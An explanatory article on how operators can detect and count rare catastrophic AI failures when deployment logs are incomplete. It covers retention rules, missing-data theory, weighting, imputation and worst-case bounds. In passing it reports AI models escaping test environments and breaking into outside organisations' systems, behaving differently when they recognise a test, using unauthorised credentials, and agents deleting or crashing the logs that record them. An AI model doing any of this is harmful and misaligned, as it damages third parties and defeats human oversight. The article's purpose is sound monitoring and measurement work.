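# Detecting and measuring rare catastrophic failures of AI systems from incomplete deployment logs

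## What deployment logs record and what they leave out

A session with an AI system, such as a chatbot or coding agent, is one conversation or one task from start to finish. The companies that run these systems usually record at least some sessions in a deployment log, which they use to fix faults and catch misuse. The log is also the obvious place to look for catastrophic failures, meaning failures so harmful that a single case matters, such as an agent wiping a company's database. These failures are hard to find because they may occur only once in many thousands or millions of sessions, and because the log is incomplete, sometimes missing the parts where the failures occurred. Finding them and estimating how many there were is a statistical problem similar to those in medical screening, fraud detection and survey sampling.

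A failure that occurs once in 50,000 sessions would happen about 200 times in ten million sessions, but a test of 1,000 sessions would miss it 98 times out of 100. Testing before release also has other weaknesses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that test prompts cover too few situations, that testers often pick them because they are likely to cause trouble, and that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. A complete log of real use would have none of these defects. It would also show how a result came about, which matters when an agent finishes its task by using a password it was not authorised to use.

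Logs can hold evidence of a serious failure for months before anyone notices it. In July 2026, after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude had reached the open internet and broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in storage for up to three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. These were test runs with the usual safeguards off, so the rate does not apply to customers' sessions.

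### Sessions missing from the log

Some sessions leave no record because the customer's contract forbids keeping one. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of its programming interface (API), which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can choose Zero Data Retention instead. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retain these customers' prompts or responses after processing a request. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar arrangement.

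Customers who want terms that limit data retention are unrepresentative of overall traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the firms that struggled with data retention come largely from regulated industries, and that the company's partners on an alternative include banks and healthcare firms. An agent's mistake would plausibly do more damage there than in the average chat.

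Anthropic's *Covered Models*, by contrast, requires at least 30 days of storage for the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, because some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. Eligible customers have a temporary exemption for the Fable models. Its planned replacement lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where automated systems scan it and alert the customer. OpenAI is building a comparable system, in which its staff learn the type of a suspected misuse but never see the content. Under both designs the sessions are stored, but an analyst at the developer who wants to count failures across all customers cannot read them.

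Resale through a cloud provider has the same effect. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, for example, gives the developers of the models it hosts no access to its logs or to customers' prompts.

Logs also lose sessions through scheduled deletion and user requests. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the standard limit for API inputs and outputs. Had that limit applied to the test runs above, the April runs would have been deleted before anyone examined them. Consumers can also delete their own chats, which Anthropic then removes from its storage within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. If an automated system has flagged a chat as a violation, however, the company may keep it for up to two years. This makes sense for enforcement, but it complicates measurement because failures the system caught can remain available after those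 it missed have been deleted.

Researchers often work with only part of the data a company stores. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, left out temporary chats, enterprise, API and coding-agent traffic, and data from users who had not agreed to its use.

Operators may also log only a sample of their traffic to save money. Those who host models on SageMaker, an AWS service, can switch on a logger that copies requests and responses to storage. *Capture data from real-time endpoint* reports that SageMaker's Python SDK samples 20% of traffic by default, and *DataCaptureConfig* recommends a lower percentage for busy services. So the services with the most sessions, and presumably the largest number of rare failures, have the strongest reason to store a small share. A newer logger for generative models, which AWS announced in *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports data capture for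 inference workloads* (2026), also has adjustable sampling. Before that, HyperPod customers had to build their own logger.

Sampling is a particular problem when a failure spans several sessions. If an attacker spreads a job over five sessions and the logger keeps each one independently with a probability of 20%, the chance that it keeps all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

Loggers also fail. The SageMaker logger stops capturing requests when the disk gets too full, to avoid slowing down the service, and AWS advises operators to keep disk use below 75%. A crash can destroy the data needed to explain it.

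### Fields missing from a stored session

A logged session can be nearly useless if the log omits its content. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for how software records its own activity, and many tools follow its field names and defaults. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that tools should not capture the instructions, inputs or outputs of calls to generative models unless the user opts in, because such content is sensitive and often large. The arguments and results of an agent's tool calls are also opt-in. The required or recommended fields include the model's name, the number of tokens (the word fragments in which usage is measured), the reason the model stopped, and the type of error if the operation ended in an error.

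If an agent deletes the wrong customer's files, a log with the default settings may show that the agent called a deletion tool and how many tokens the model used. The error field is blank because the deletion worked, so nothing in the entry distinguishes it from a correct deletion. Content capture is off by default, so an operator has to decide to turn it on. For production systems, the standard suggests storing the captured content separately, under tighter access controls.

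Contracts can also exclude fields from logs. Under its Modified Abuse Monitoring option, OpenAI leaves the customer's content out of its abuse logs except in rare cases involving images and files, so the logs otherwise contain at most metadata. The SageMaker logger lets an operator store only the requests or only the responses, but a response such as "yes, double the dose" is hard to judge without the question.

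### Stored sessions that nobody has checked

A session counts as a known failure only if a person or a model has labeled it as one. Most sessions are never labeled either way. In Anthropic's case, the transcripts were stored but unlabeled, because nobody had looked through them before the review began on 23 July. The review had identified all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic conceded that it and its testing partner could both have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

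In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected AI incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and public post-mortems, and classed 53% of the 36 verifiable ones as silent. These failures set off no alarm and were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. The sample is small and includes only incidents that became public. It excludes failures that nobody discovered, which is a reason to suspect that the true share of silent failures is higher.

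### Why the reason for a gap matters

How well a log can estimate the failure rate depends on how its gaps relate to the failures, so a log missing 80% of its sessions can give a much better estimate than one missing 5%. Statisticians classify these relationships with a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin's work in 1976. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (Dervovic and Cashmore, 2025) applies the scheme to missing labels. Let X be what the operator can observe about a session, let Y be 1 if the session was a failure and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if Y is missing.

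Data are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if the probability that a record is missing does not depend on the session: P(M=1 | X, Y) = P(M=1). For example, a logger might store each request with 20% probability, regardless of its content. The stored requests are then a random sample of all requests.

Data are *missing at random* (MAR) if the chance of a gap depends only on things the operator has observed: P(M=1 | X, Y) = P(M=1 | X). For certain models and customers with no-retention terms, OpenAI reserves the right to keep content that its classifiers flag, with retention otherwise unchanged. If the operator of such a system records the classifier's score for every session, including those whose content it discards, the score fully explains which content is missing. If the operator discards the scores too, it can no longer argue that the data are MAR.

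Data are *missing not at random* (MNAR) if whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. For example, an agent might get stuck in a loop and fill the disk with output, which stops the logger from recording the session in which the agent failed. A disk that fills up during an ordinary traffic peak is a much milder problem, but the two gaps may look identical.

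Logs missing because of no-retention contracts could be MAR or MNAR. If hospitals refuse storage more often than shops do, and billing records show which customers are hospitals, the missing logs are MAR as long as hospitals without logs have failures as often as hospitals with them. If the hospitals that refuse storage also give agents the riskiest work, the missing logs are MNAR. Dervovic and Cashmore note that the three cases are difficult to tell apart without access to the process that generated the data. They also assume that X is complete, which suits sessions that were stored but not labeled, but for a session the operator never stored, X may contain only an invoice entry.

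### A worked example

Suppose a service runs 10,000,000 sessions and stores 8,000,000 of them. The stored sessions contain 100 catastrophic failures, and the 2,000,000 unstored ones contain another 100. A monitor, which automatically selects sessions for review, flags 10,000 of the stored sessions. People review all 10,000 without error and find 60 failures.

| | Failures | Harmless sessions | Total |
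|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and flagged | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |
| Stored, not flagged | 40 | 7,989,960 | 7,990,000 |
| Not stored | 100 | 1,999,900 | 2,000,000 |
| All sessions | 200 | 9,999,800 | 10,000,000 |

The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all sessions that are failures. Here it is 200 in 10,000,000, or 1 in 50,000. *Recall*, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of true failures that the monitor flags. It is 60% among stored sessions (60 of 100 failures) and 30% among all sessions (60 of 200). Both figures are correct, but if a company reports the first and readers assume it covers all sessions, they will think the monitor catches twice as many failures as it does.

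*Specificity* is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor leaves alone, here 99.88% of the stored ones. *Precision* is the share of flagged sessions that are true failures, and it is 0.6%: for every real failure, reviewers read about 166 sessions in which nothing was wrong. That looks like a bad monitor, but the low base rate is mostly to blame. Precision follows from the other measures:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

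If the base rate were 1 in 100, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 83%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even less useful. In the stored sessions, where the base rate is about 1 in 100,000, this monitor's accuracy is 99.88%, lower than the 99.999% that a monitor would achieve by never flagging anything.

Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on the consequences of false alarms and misses. A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, and any wrongful interruption may harm a customer. At five minutes per session, the reviewers in the example spend roughly 14 hours for each failure they find. A miss allows damage that catching the failure would have prevented. If that damage costs millions, 14 hours of review is well worth it. But for failures that have never happened, nobody can estimate the damage with much confidence.

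The operator can see only part of the table. It knows how many sessions it ran, stored and flagged, and it knows the result of the review, so it can calculate precision. It knows about only 60 of the failures. It cannot see the 40 in stored but unflagged sessions or the 100 in unstored sessions, so it cannot calculate either version of recall or the base rate. If the 2,000,000 unstored sessions were missing completely at random, they should contain about 25 failures, a quarter of the 100 in stored sessions. They contain four times that many, but the operator cannot notice the discrepancy because it has neither number.

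### Finding failures and counting them

An operator might use this log to build a better detector or to estimate how many failures occurred. Both require labelled sessions, but sessions that help with one can undermine the other.

The 10,000 reviewed sessions are reasonably good for training a detector because they include both 60 real failures and thousands of harmless sessions that resemble failures. A learning algorithm needs both to tell them apart. The reviewed sessions are unsuitable for estimating the base rate, since their failure rate of 0.6% is 300 times the true figure. A random sample of 10,000 stored sessions would give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate among stored sessions, but about 88% of such samples would contain no failures for a detector to learn from.

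Detectors and rate estimates therefore need different repairs. A detector can learn from data in which failures are far too common, provided that someone readjusts its probabilities or threshold afterwards. It also needs varied examples, and the 60 known failures are all of kinds that the old monitor could already recognise, so other kinds have to be found. A rate estimate doesn't need variety, but it does need the inclusion probability, which is each session's chance of being stored and reviewed. Research on missing labels has concentrated on training. Dervovic and Cashmore observe that work on learning from partly labelled data generally assumes a fully labelled test set, and their paper addresses the case where test labels are missing too. Their experiments go up to 30% missing labels, whereas 99.9% of all sessions in the example above have no label.

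## Correcting for missing data under the missing-at-random assumption

An operator often doesn't know how the gaps in its log arose, so it would prefer to ignore that process when analyzing the data. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives the conditions under which it can. For Bayesian and other likelihood-based methods, the data must be MAR, and the parameters behind the gaps must be distinct from the ones the analyst wants to estimate, so that learning how often the logger fails gives no information about how often the agent fails. Methods that judge an estimate by how it would vary over repeated samples, such as ordinary confidence intervals, also require the gaps to be unrelated to the observed values, which is close to requiring MCAR.

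Under MAR, among sessions that look the same in every recorded respect, those with labels fail as often as those without. The labelled sessions still need not be a fair sample of all sessions. If reviewers mostly read agent sessions, the failure rate among reviewed sessions is still wrong for the service as a whole.

As before, X is what the operator has recorded about a session, and Y is 1 if the session was a failure and 0 otherwise. Let R be 1 if the label Y is available and 0 if it is missing. The inclusion probability π(X) is the chance that a session with features X has a label, and m(X) is the chance that a session with features X is a failure. The base rate θ is the average of m(X) over all sessions.

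The methods also need π(X) to be above zero for every kind of session, a condition called positivity. The log in the worked example violates it, because nobody reviewed any of the 7,990,000 stored sessions that the monitor did not flag. Suppose, then, that the operator also reviews a random 1% of them, or 79,900 sessions.

### Weighting the labelled sessions

Inverse-probability weighting counts each labelled session as 1/π(X) sessions. A session that had a 1% chance of review stands for itself and 99 others like it. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace the idea to work on surveys by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. For n sessions, the estimate is

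θ̂ = (1/n) × the sum of R·Y / π(X)

To see why it works, write E for an average over all sessions:

E[R·Y / π(X)] = E[π(X)·m(X) / π(X)] = E[m(X)] = θ

The first step uses MAR. Among sessions with the same X, whether a session is labeled is independent of whether it is a failure, so the average of R·Y is π(X) times m(X).

The estimate is therefore right on average, but when failures are rare, a single estimate can be far from that average. The stored sessions contain 100 failures. Reviewers find 60 of them among the flagged sessions, each with a weight of 1. The other 40 each have a 1% chance of landing in the random sample, and each one that does counts as 100. In 67% of samples none of the 40 appears, and the estimate is 60. In 27% exactly one appears and the estimate is 160, and in the remaining 6% the estimate is 260 or more, so no sample gives the true count of 100.

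A failure with inclusion probability π adds (1 − π)/π to the variance of the estimated count. This contribution is 0 for a flagged session (π = 1), 9 when π is 10%, and 99 when π is 1%. The 40 unflagged failures add 99 each, or 3,960 in total, which gives a standard deviation of about 63.

Analysts often cap extreme weights. If this operator caps them at 20, a sample with one unflagged failure gives an estimate of 80 instead of 160, but the average estimate over all possible samples falls from 100 to 68. Dropping the sessions with extreme weights is worse because, as Kang and Schafer point out, labelled cases with low inclusion probabilities are the most informative about the unlabelled ones.

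All this assumes that the operator knows π(X), as it does when it has drawn the sample itself. Otherwise it has to estimate the probabilities, typically with a logistic regression of R on X, and when a probability is near zero, a small error in it changes the weight a lot. If the true probability is 1% and the model gives 0.5%, each failure counts as 200 instead of 100. *Data integration using propensity score weighting under missing at random* (2026) still assumes MAR, but develops weights for outcomes that come only from a nonrandom sample, as is usual with failures that users or reviewers happened to notice.

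### Predicting the missing outcomes

Outcome regression models the probability of failure, m(X), instead of the probability of being labelled, π(X). The analyst fits a model m̂ to the labelled sessions, uses it to predict a failure probability for every session, labelled or not, and averages the predictions. Under MAR, the relationship between X and Y is the same in both groups, so a model that is correct for labelled sessions is also correct for unlabelled ones. Because the method uses no weights, a single failed session cannot add 100 failures to the estimated total.

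Outcome regression can give a stable but badly wrong estimate because it relies on extrapolation, whereas weighting gives an unstable estimate. In the example, the monitor flagged nearly all the known failures, so the prediction for unflagged sessions depends heavily on the form of the model. One model might put their failure rate at 1 in 200,000, which implies 40 failures, and another at 1 in 50,000, which implies 160. The 79,900 randomly reviewed sessions would contain 0.4 failures on average under the first model and 1.6 under the second, so finding one failure in that sample would be compatible with both.

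### Doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

θ̂ = the mean over all sessions of m̂(X) + (R / π̂(X)) × (Y − m̂(X))

Here m̂ and π̂ are the fitted versions of m and π. The first term is the regression prediction. The second term corrects it by adding the prediction errors from the labelled sessions, weighted to represent all sessions. Kang and Schafer credit this form to Cassel, Särndal and Wretman (1976), and a more general version to Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994).

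One correct model is enough, because the average error of the estimate is a product:

E[θ̂] − θ = E[(m̂(X) − m(X)) × (1 − π(X)/π̂(X))]

The bias is the product of the outcome model's error and the inclusion model's error, so it is zero if either model is right. If the outcome model is right, this holds whatever the weights are. If the inclusion model is right, the correction removes any bias in the predictions. When both models are slightly off, the bias is smaller than either error. For example, predictions that are 10% too low and inclusion probabilities that are 10% too high leave an error of about 1%.

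Multiplying the two factors can also make the error larger. Suppose the true inclusion probability is 1% but the model estimates it as 0.1%. The second factor is then 1 − 10 = −9. If the outcome model also predicts twice the true failure rate, the estimated rate averages −8 times the true rate.

Kang and Schafer built a simulation to see what happens when both models are wrong but look fine. Half the outcomes were missing, and the analyst saw distorted versions of the variables that really mattered. In one typical sample the wrong outcome model explained 81% of the variance, so an analyst would have had little reason to distrust it. Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025), in *Rescuing double robustness*, repeated the experiment and got the following typical (root-mean-square) errors around a true mean of 210:

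| Estimator, both models wrong | 200 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 9.7 | 11.1 |
| Doubly robust | 21.9 | 77.6 |
| Doubly robust with clipping | 3.8 | 2.2 |

More data made the doubly robust estimator worse. The median error with 1,000 cases was only 5.3, so a minority of samples with enormous weights caused most of the error. Testa and colleagues propose the clipped version in the last row, which limits the correction so that the final estimate stays between the regression and weighting estimates, or within a small margin of them. Its error can then exceed the larger of their two errors only by that margin. With 1,000 cases, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary version.

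Regression does not always perform best. In *Comment*, their reply to Kang and Schafer, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) observed that the simulation favored extrapolation, and that one could equally well design one in which regression performs badly. They suggested a hybrid that uses regression where the inclusion probability is very small and a doubly robust formula elsewhere. For a deployment log, this would mean using regression where there are almost no known failures to fit it to.

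Double robustness also doesn't solve the problem of having few observed failures. If every unflagged session in the example is given the same predicted failure rate, whatever it is, the doubly robust formula returns 60, 160 or 260, just as weighting did. This is because the correction subtracts as many failures as the predictions add, leaving 100 for each one found. A better outcome model would reduce the jumps between these estimates, but only if it gave the unflagged failures probabilities well above zero, and a model that could do that would already be a much better monitor.

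### Filling in missing labels

Imputation fills each gap with a value predicted from the observed data, after which the analyst can treat the data set as complete. Filling each missing label with its most likely value fails for rare events, because it imputes no failures unless some session's failure probability reaches 50%. In the example, the probability is about 1 in 200,000 for an unflagged session and 0.6% for a flagged one, so both would be labeled "harmless", as would a session with a probability of 40%.

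The analyst should instead draw each missing label at random according to its predicted probability. Over 7,990,000 unflagged sessions, draws at 1 in 200,000 produce about 40 failures. The draws won't identify which sessions failed, but the count will be about right. Dervovic and Cashmore impute missing test labels this way. They stress that the method needs well-calibrated probabilities, which many modern models don't produce by default. When failures are rare, even a tiny error in the predicted probability can badly distort the count. A model that predicts 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 200,000 imputes 80 failures instead of 40.

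A single round of draws still has a problem, since the analysis treats guesses as facts and reports too much certainty. Multiple imputation repeats the draws to produce k completed data sets, analyses each one, and averages the k estimates. Rubin's rule then gives the total variance:

T = W + (1 + 1/k) × B

W is the average variance within the data sets, the uncertainty that would remain even if nothing were missing. B is the variance of the estimates between data sets, which reflects the missing information. The total variance is W + B + B/k. *Why and when multiple imputation works* explains that the B/k term is needed because the average of k estimates is itself slightly random when k is finite. *MISNN* (2023) also warns that leaving this term out understates the variance.

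Suppose five completed data sets contain 96, 104, 91, 108 and 101 failures. Their average is 100, and the variance between them, B, is 44.5. If the aim is to estimate the underlying failure rate, the variance within each data set, W, is about 100, because a count of rare events has a chance variance about equal to the count. The total variance is then T = 100 + 1.2 × 44.5 = 153.4, which gives a standard deviation of 12.4, compared with 10 from W alone.

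Even 12.4 is probably far too small. All five data sets came from one model with one set of probabilities, so the spread between them reflects only the randomness of the draws. A model fitted to 60 flagged failures and perhaps one unflagged failure could easily be wrong by a factor of three about the unflagged sessions. Rubin's rule is valid only for "proper" imputation, which also redraws the model's parameters for each data set so that B includes this uncertainty. The imputation model must also be compatible with the later analysis. *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching* (2026) notes that when it isn't, the rule can overstate or understate the variance. This could happen if an analyst compared failure rates across customer types after imputing labels with a model that ignored customer type.

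### Filling in missing fields

Individual fields can also be missing, and filling them with typical values can hide a rare failure. Suppose a log normally records how many files an agent deleted, but the field is blank for a session in which the agent deleted 40,000. If the analyst fills in 2, the median for similar sessions, the session looks like thousands of others in which nothing went wrong.

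Filling in a missing value with a random draw instead of the median barely helps. About 99,999 in 100,000 stored sessions are harmless, so a draw from the general distribution will almost always be a value typical of a harmless session. If the analyst knows that the session failed, the imputation model should use that label and draw from the values seen in other failures, but this isn't possible for unlabelled sessions.

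A detector may work better if its inputs preserve the fact that a field was missing. Suppose a field is missing in 0.1% of harmless sessions and 20% of failures, perhaps because runaway agents tend to crash the logger. Among stored sessions, where the base rate of failure is 1 in 80,000, a missing field then raises the probability of failure about 200-fold, to about 1 in 400. A developer can keep this signal by adding an input that records whether the field was missing, regardless of the value used to fill it.

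Imputation therefore has different standards for prediction and estimation. To estimate the average number of deleted files, the analyst needs filled values with the right distribution, and a link between blanks and failures that the other fields don't explain will bias the result. A detector only needs inputs that separate failures from harmless sessions, so the same link helps it. Dervovic and Cashmore cite a 2024 result by Morvan and colleagues that, for almost any way of filling in missing inputs and any reason for the gaps, a model trained on the filled data can approach the best possible predictions as the data grow. A log with 60 known failures is far from that limit. A detector that relies on blanks will also get worse when someone repairs the logging fault that causes them.

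### Why unstored sessions are harder than unlabelled ones

When a session is stored but unlabelled, the operator can make MAR true by design. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives content moderation as an example. Two AI models assess the risk of every post, and a moderator can either judge which assessment is better or, at greater expense, investigate the post fully. The paper's method selects one of these options, or neither, at random, with probabilities that depend only on the post and the two assessments. Since those are available for every post, the labels are missing at random.

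Reviewers who pick sessions by intuition offer no such guarantee, but the operator has the transcripts they saw. It may be able to reconstruct their choices from the topic, the tools the agent used and any complaint from the user. If it reduces each transcript to a single risk score, though, MAR has to hold given that score alone, and reviewers may have reacted to something the score leaves out.

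For an unstored session, X may be little more than a billing record. The missing-at-random assumption then means that sessions with similar bills fail equally often whether or not the customer allowed storage. This is a much stronger assumption than it would be if X described the session in detail, and we cannot test it using the log.

The worked example shows how much the estimate depends on the metadata. The calculation assumes for now that every stored session has a correct label, so the operator knows of all 100 stored failures. Without useful metadata, the operator must assign every session the same inclusion probability of 80%, and weighting gives 100/0.8 = 125 failures, although the true number is 200. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 114 to 136, which is narrow but excludes the true number.

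Now suppose that billing records separate banks and hospitals from everyone else:

| Customers | All sessions | Stored sessions | Failures in stored sessions | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and hospitals | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Others | 7,000,000 | 7,000,000 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 100 | | 200 |

With this extra variable, weighting gives the correct number of failures, provided that bank and hospital sessions fail equally often whether or not they are stored. If the unstored ones failed twice as often as the stored ones, there would be 300 failures in all, but the weighted estimate from the same log would still be 200.

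### Selective labels

In the selective labels problem, an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it approved the loan, and a hospital learns a test result only if a doctor ordered the test. The problem also arises when reviewers read only what a monitor flags. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) treats it as a special case of MAR, assuming that the decision depended only on recorded features. The paper also considers that the population of interest may differ from the one that produced the labels. A developer faces both problems when it has labelled only some of its chat sessions and wants to know how well its monitor will work on agent sessions.

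Their June 2026 estimator is a doubly robust formula for this combined problem. Call the old population the source and the new one the target. The quantity of interest is the average loss of a fixed prediction model in the target, where the loss L measures how wrong a prediction was, for example 1 for a missed failure and 0 for a correct verdict. The estimator first predicts L from X and averages the predictions over unlabelled target sessions. It then corrects them with the errors in labelled source sessions, each weighted by

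w(X) = P(target | X) / P(source and labelled | X)

This ratio is the number of target sessions of a given kind per labelled source session of that kind. If the combined data contain 500 target sessions and 5 labelled source sessions of some kind, each of the 5 gets a weight of 100. So a single missed failure can dominate the error in the estimate here too.

The method needs four assumptions. Labelling in the source must be as good as random given X, and every kind of source session must have some chance of being labelled. The target must not contain kinds of session that are extremely rare in the source. Finally, the relationship between X and Y must be the same in both populations. This last assumption is hard to meet for AI systems because, if X describes only the user's request, a new version of the model will change how often a given request ends in failure.

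Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained a prediction model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. The first experiment used real patients but simulated outcomes and labels, so the true error was known. Older patients had a higher risk, and their chance of having a label fell as the researchers strengthened the selection, while the overall share of patients with labels stayed near 30%. The new estimator had less bias at all three hospitals than alternatives that corrected only for selective labels, only for the change of population, or for both with weights alone. Its advantage in total error was less consistent. One of the partial corrections did about as well at two of the hospitals, and the results at the third were too uncertain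 to rank the estimators.

A second experiment used real laboratory results, which existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. For a marker of cardiac stress, correcting for selective labels alone gave a much lower estimate of the error than the full estimator did at two of the three hospitals. Nobody can tell which estimate was more accurate, because the missing tests were never done. In both experiments, failures were far more common than 1 in 50,000, and labels were more plentiful than in most deployment logs.

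Ulichney and Coston also violated their assumptions one at a time in simulations. Their estimator performed fairly well when some kinds of source session had no labels. But when they added a hidden variable that affected both the outcome and the chance of a label, every estimator, including theirs, became more biased as the variable's influence grew. A customer who switches off storage for its riskiest jobs introduces this kind of variable.

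## What theory allows when failures cause the gaps in the log

A severe failure can prevent the log from recording it. An agent that exhausts a server's memory may crash the logger running on the same machine, and an agent with permission to delete files may delete the logs. A user harmed by bad advice may leave the service, so the session is stored but nobody labels it a failure. Someone who uses a model to plan a crime has a reason to delete the chat afterwards, or to use the model through a customer whose contract forbids storing chats. In each case the gap depends on the failure, so the data are MNAR unless the recorded features explain the connection. When the data are MNAR, weighting, imputation and the doubly robust estimator are biased, however many sessions the operator collects.

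The worked example has this flaw, since the log holds 80% of the harmless sessions but only half of the 200 failures. Suppose again that all 8,000,000 stored sessions have correct labels. The operator then knows of 100 failures, and knows only that the other 2,000,000 sessions took place.

### Why nobody can test the assumption from the log

The operator can see three numbers: 100 stored failures, 7,999,900 stored harmless sessions and 2,000,000 unstored sessions. Two very different explanations fit them equally well:

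| | MAR explanation | MNAR explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Chance that the log keeps a failure | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that the log keeps a harmless session | 80% | 80% |
| Expected failures in the log | 100 | 100 |
| Failures in all | 125 | 200 |

Ten times as many sessions would multiply the three observed numbers by ten and leave the tie in place.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, showed that the same problem affects far more complicated models. Any model of incomplete data can be split into three factors:

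P(observed values | pattern of gaps) × P(pattern of gaps) × P(missing values | observed values, pattern of gaps)

To calculate how well the model fits, the analyst sums over all possible missing values, so the third factor adds up to 1 and drops out. The analyst can therefore take any fitted MNAR model, replace the third factor with one based on MAR, and leave the other two alone. This changes the predictions for the missing values but not the fit. In the example, the replacement turns the MNAR explanation into the MAR one. It gives the unstored sessions the same failure rate as the stored ones, which lowers the predicted number of failures among them from 100 to 25.

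The general version of this swap fills the gaps using the fitted model's overall distribution. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026), in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, explain that the result is MAR only if this leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The MNAR explanation above fails this condition. At its overall rate of 1 in 50,000, the unstored sessions would get 40 failures, for a total of 140. The log would then hold 71% of failures and 80% of harmless sessions, which still isn't MAR. A MAR explanation does exist, but it needs a different base rate. Morikawa and colleagues credit the general result, for data with finitely many possible values, to work by Robins and Gill in 1997.

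Some assumptions about missing data have testable consequences. If two yes-or-no fields can each be missing, the observed data have eight free quantities. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) describes models with only seven parameters, including one that assumes MAR, so real data could contradict them. If only a single label can be missing, the observed data have two free quantities and the MAR model has two parameters, so the data cannot contradict MAR.

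### Worst-case bounds

An operator who refuses to assume anything about the unstored sessions can still put limits on the failure rate. The economist Charles Manski began developing this approach in 1989, and Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, sets out the derivation. It starts by splitting the failure rate θ into two parts:

θ = P(failure | stored) × P(stored) + P(failure | unstored) × P(unstored)

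The operator knows every term except P(failure | unstored), which we can call q. The first part is 100 in 8,000,000, times 80%, or 0.001%. So

θ = 0.001% + 20% × q

Since q must lie between 0 and 1, the failure rate lies between 0.001% and 20.001%, or between 100 and 2,000,100 failures. The width of the range of rates equals the share of missing sessions, so a longer log with the same share missing does not narrow it.

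Worst-case bounds are much less informative for rare events than for common ones. *Inference with Imputed Data* (Manski, 2022) applies them to the poverty rate of American families in 2001, when many families had left income questions unanswered. The rate could have been anywhere from 11.0% to 31.5%, and the Census Bureau estimated it at 14.6% by imputing the missing answers. The upper limit is about three times the lower one, compared with 20,000 times in the example of AI failures. The lower limit in that example is still useful because it proves that at least 100 failures happened.

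The monitor's recall is just as uncertain. It flagged 60 failures, so its recall over all sessions lies somewhere between 0.003% and 60%.

If reviewers had read only the 10,000 flagged sessions, the possible number of failures would range from 60 to 9,990,060. Reading a random sample of the unflagged stored sessions would narrow that range greatly, because reviewers could estimate the number of failures among those sessions to within sampling error, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about the 2,000,000 sessions that nobody stored.

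### Sensitivity analysis

Nobody believes that every unstored session was a catastrophe. A sensitivity analysis lets the operator say how different the unstored sessions might be, and see what follows. Suppose they fail k times as often as the stored ones. The stored rate is 1 in 80,000, so the unstored sessions contain 25k failures and the total is

100 + 25k

| k | Failures in all | Share of failures in the log | Monitor's recall over all sessions |
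|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same rate) | 125 | 80% | 48% |
| 4 (the true value) | 200 | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 350 | 29% | 17% |

The log contains no information about k, but other evidence might. For example, engineers could crash the agent on purpose in a test environment and count how often the logger keeps the record. If the logger kept half of the crashed sessions and 80% of normal ones, and real failures behaved like the staged crashes, k would be 4.

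The operator can also work backwards from a decision. If it would withdraw the agent after 500 failures, the total reaches 500 at k = 16, where unstored sessions fail 16 times as often as stored ones. It is easier to debate whether that ratio is plausible than to debate the failure rate itself.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) generalizes this method. For each kind of case, the analyst sets lower and upper limits on how much the failure rate among unlabeled cases may differ from the rate among labeled ones. Allowing no difference gives MAR, and removing both limits gives the worst-case bounds. The analyst can, for example, limit k, the ratio of the two rates. If the operator assumes that k is between 0.5 and 10, the total is between about 113 and 350.

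Recorded features affect which values of k are plausible. In the example, all the unstored sessions belong to banks and hospitals, whose stored and unstored sessions both fail at a rate of 1 in 20,000, so k is 1 within this group even though it is 4 overall. An operator with billing records no longer has to allow for differences between types of customer, and could defend a narrower range for k. However, each unit of k now adds more failures to the total, which is 100 + 100k. If k is between 0.5 and 2, the total is between 150 and 300 failures.

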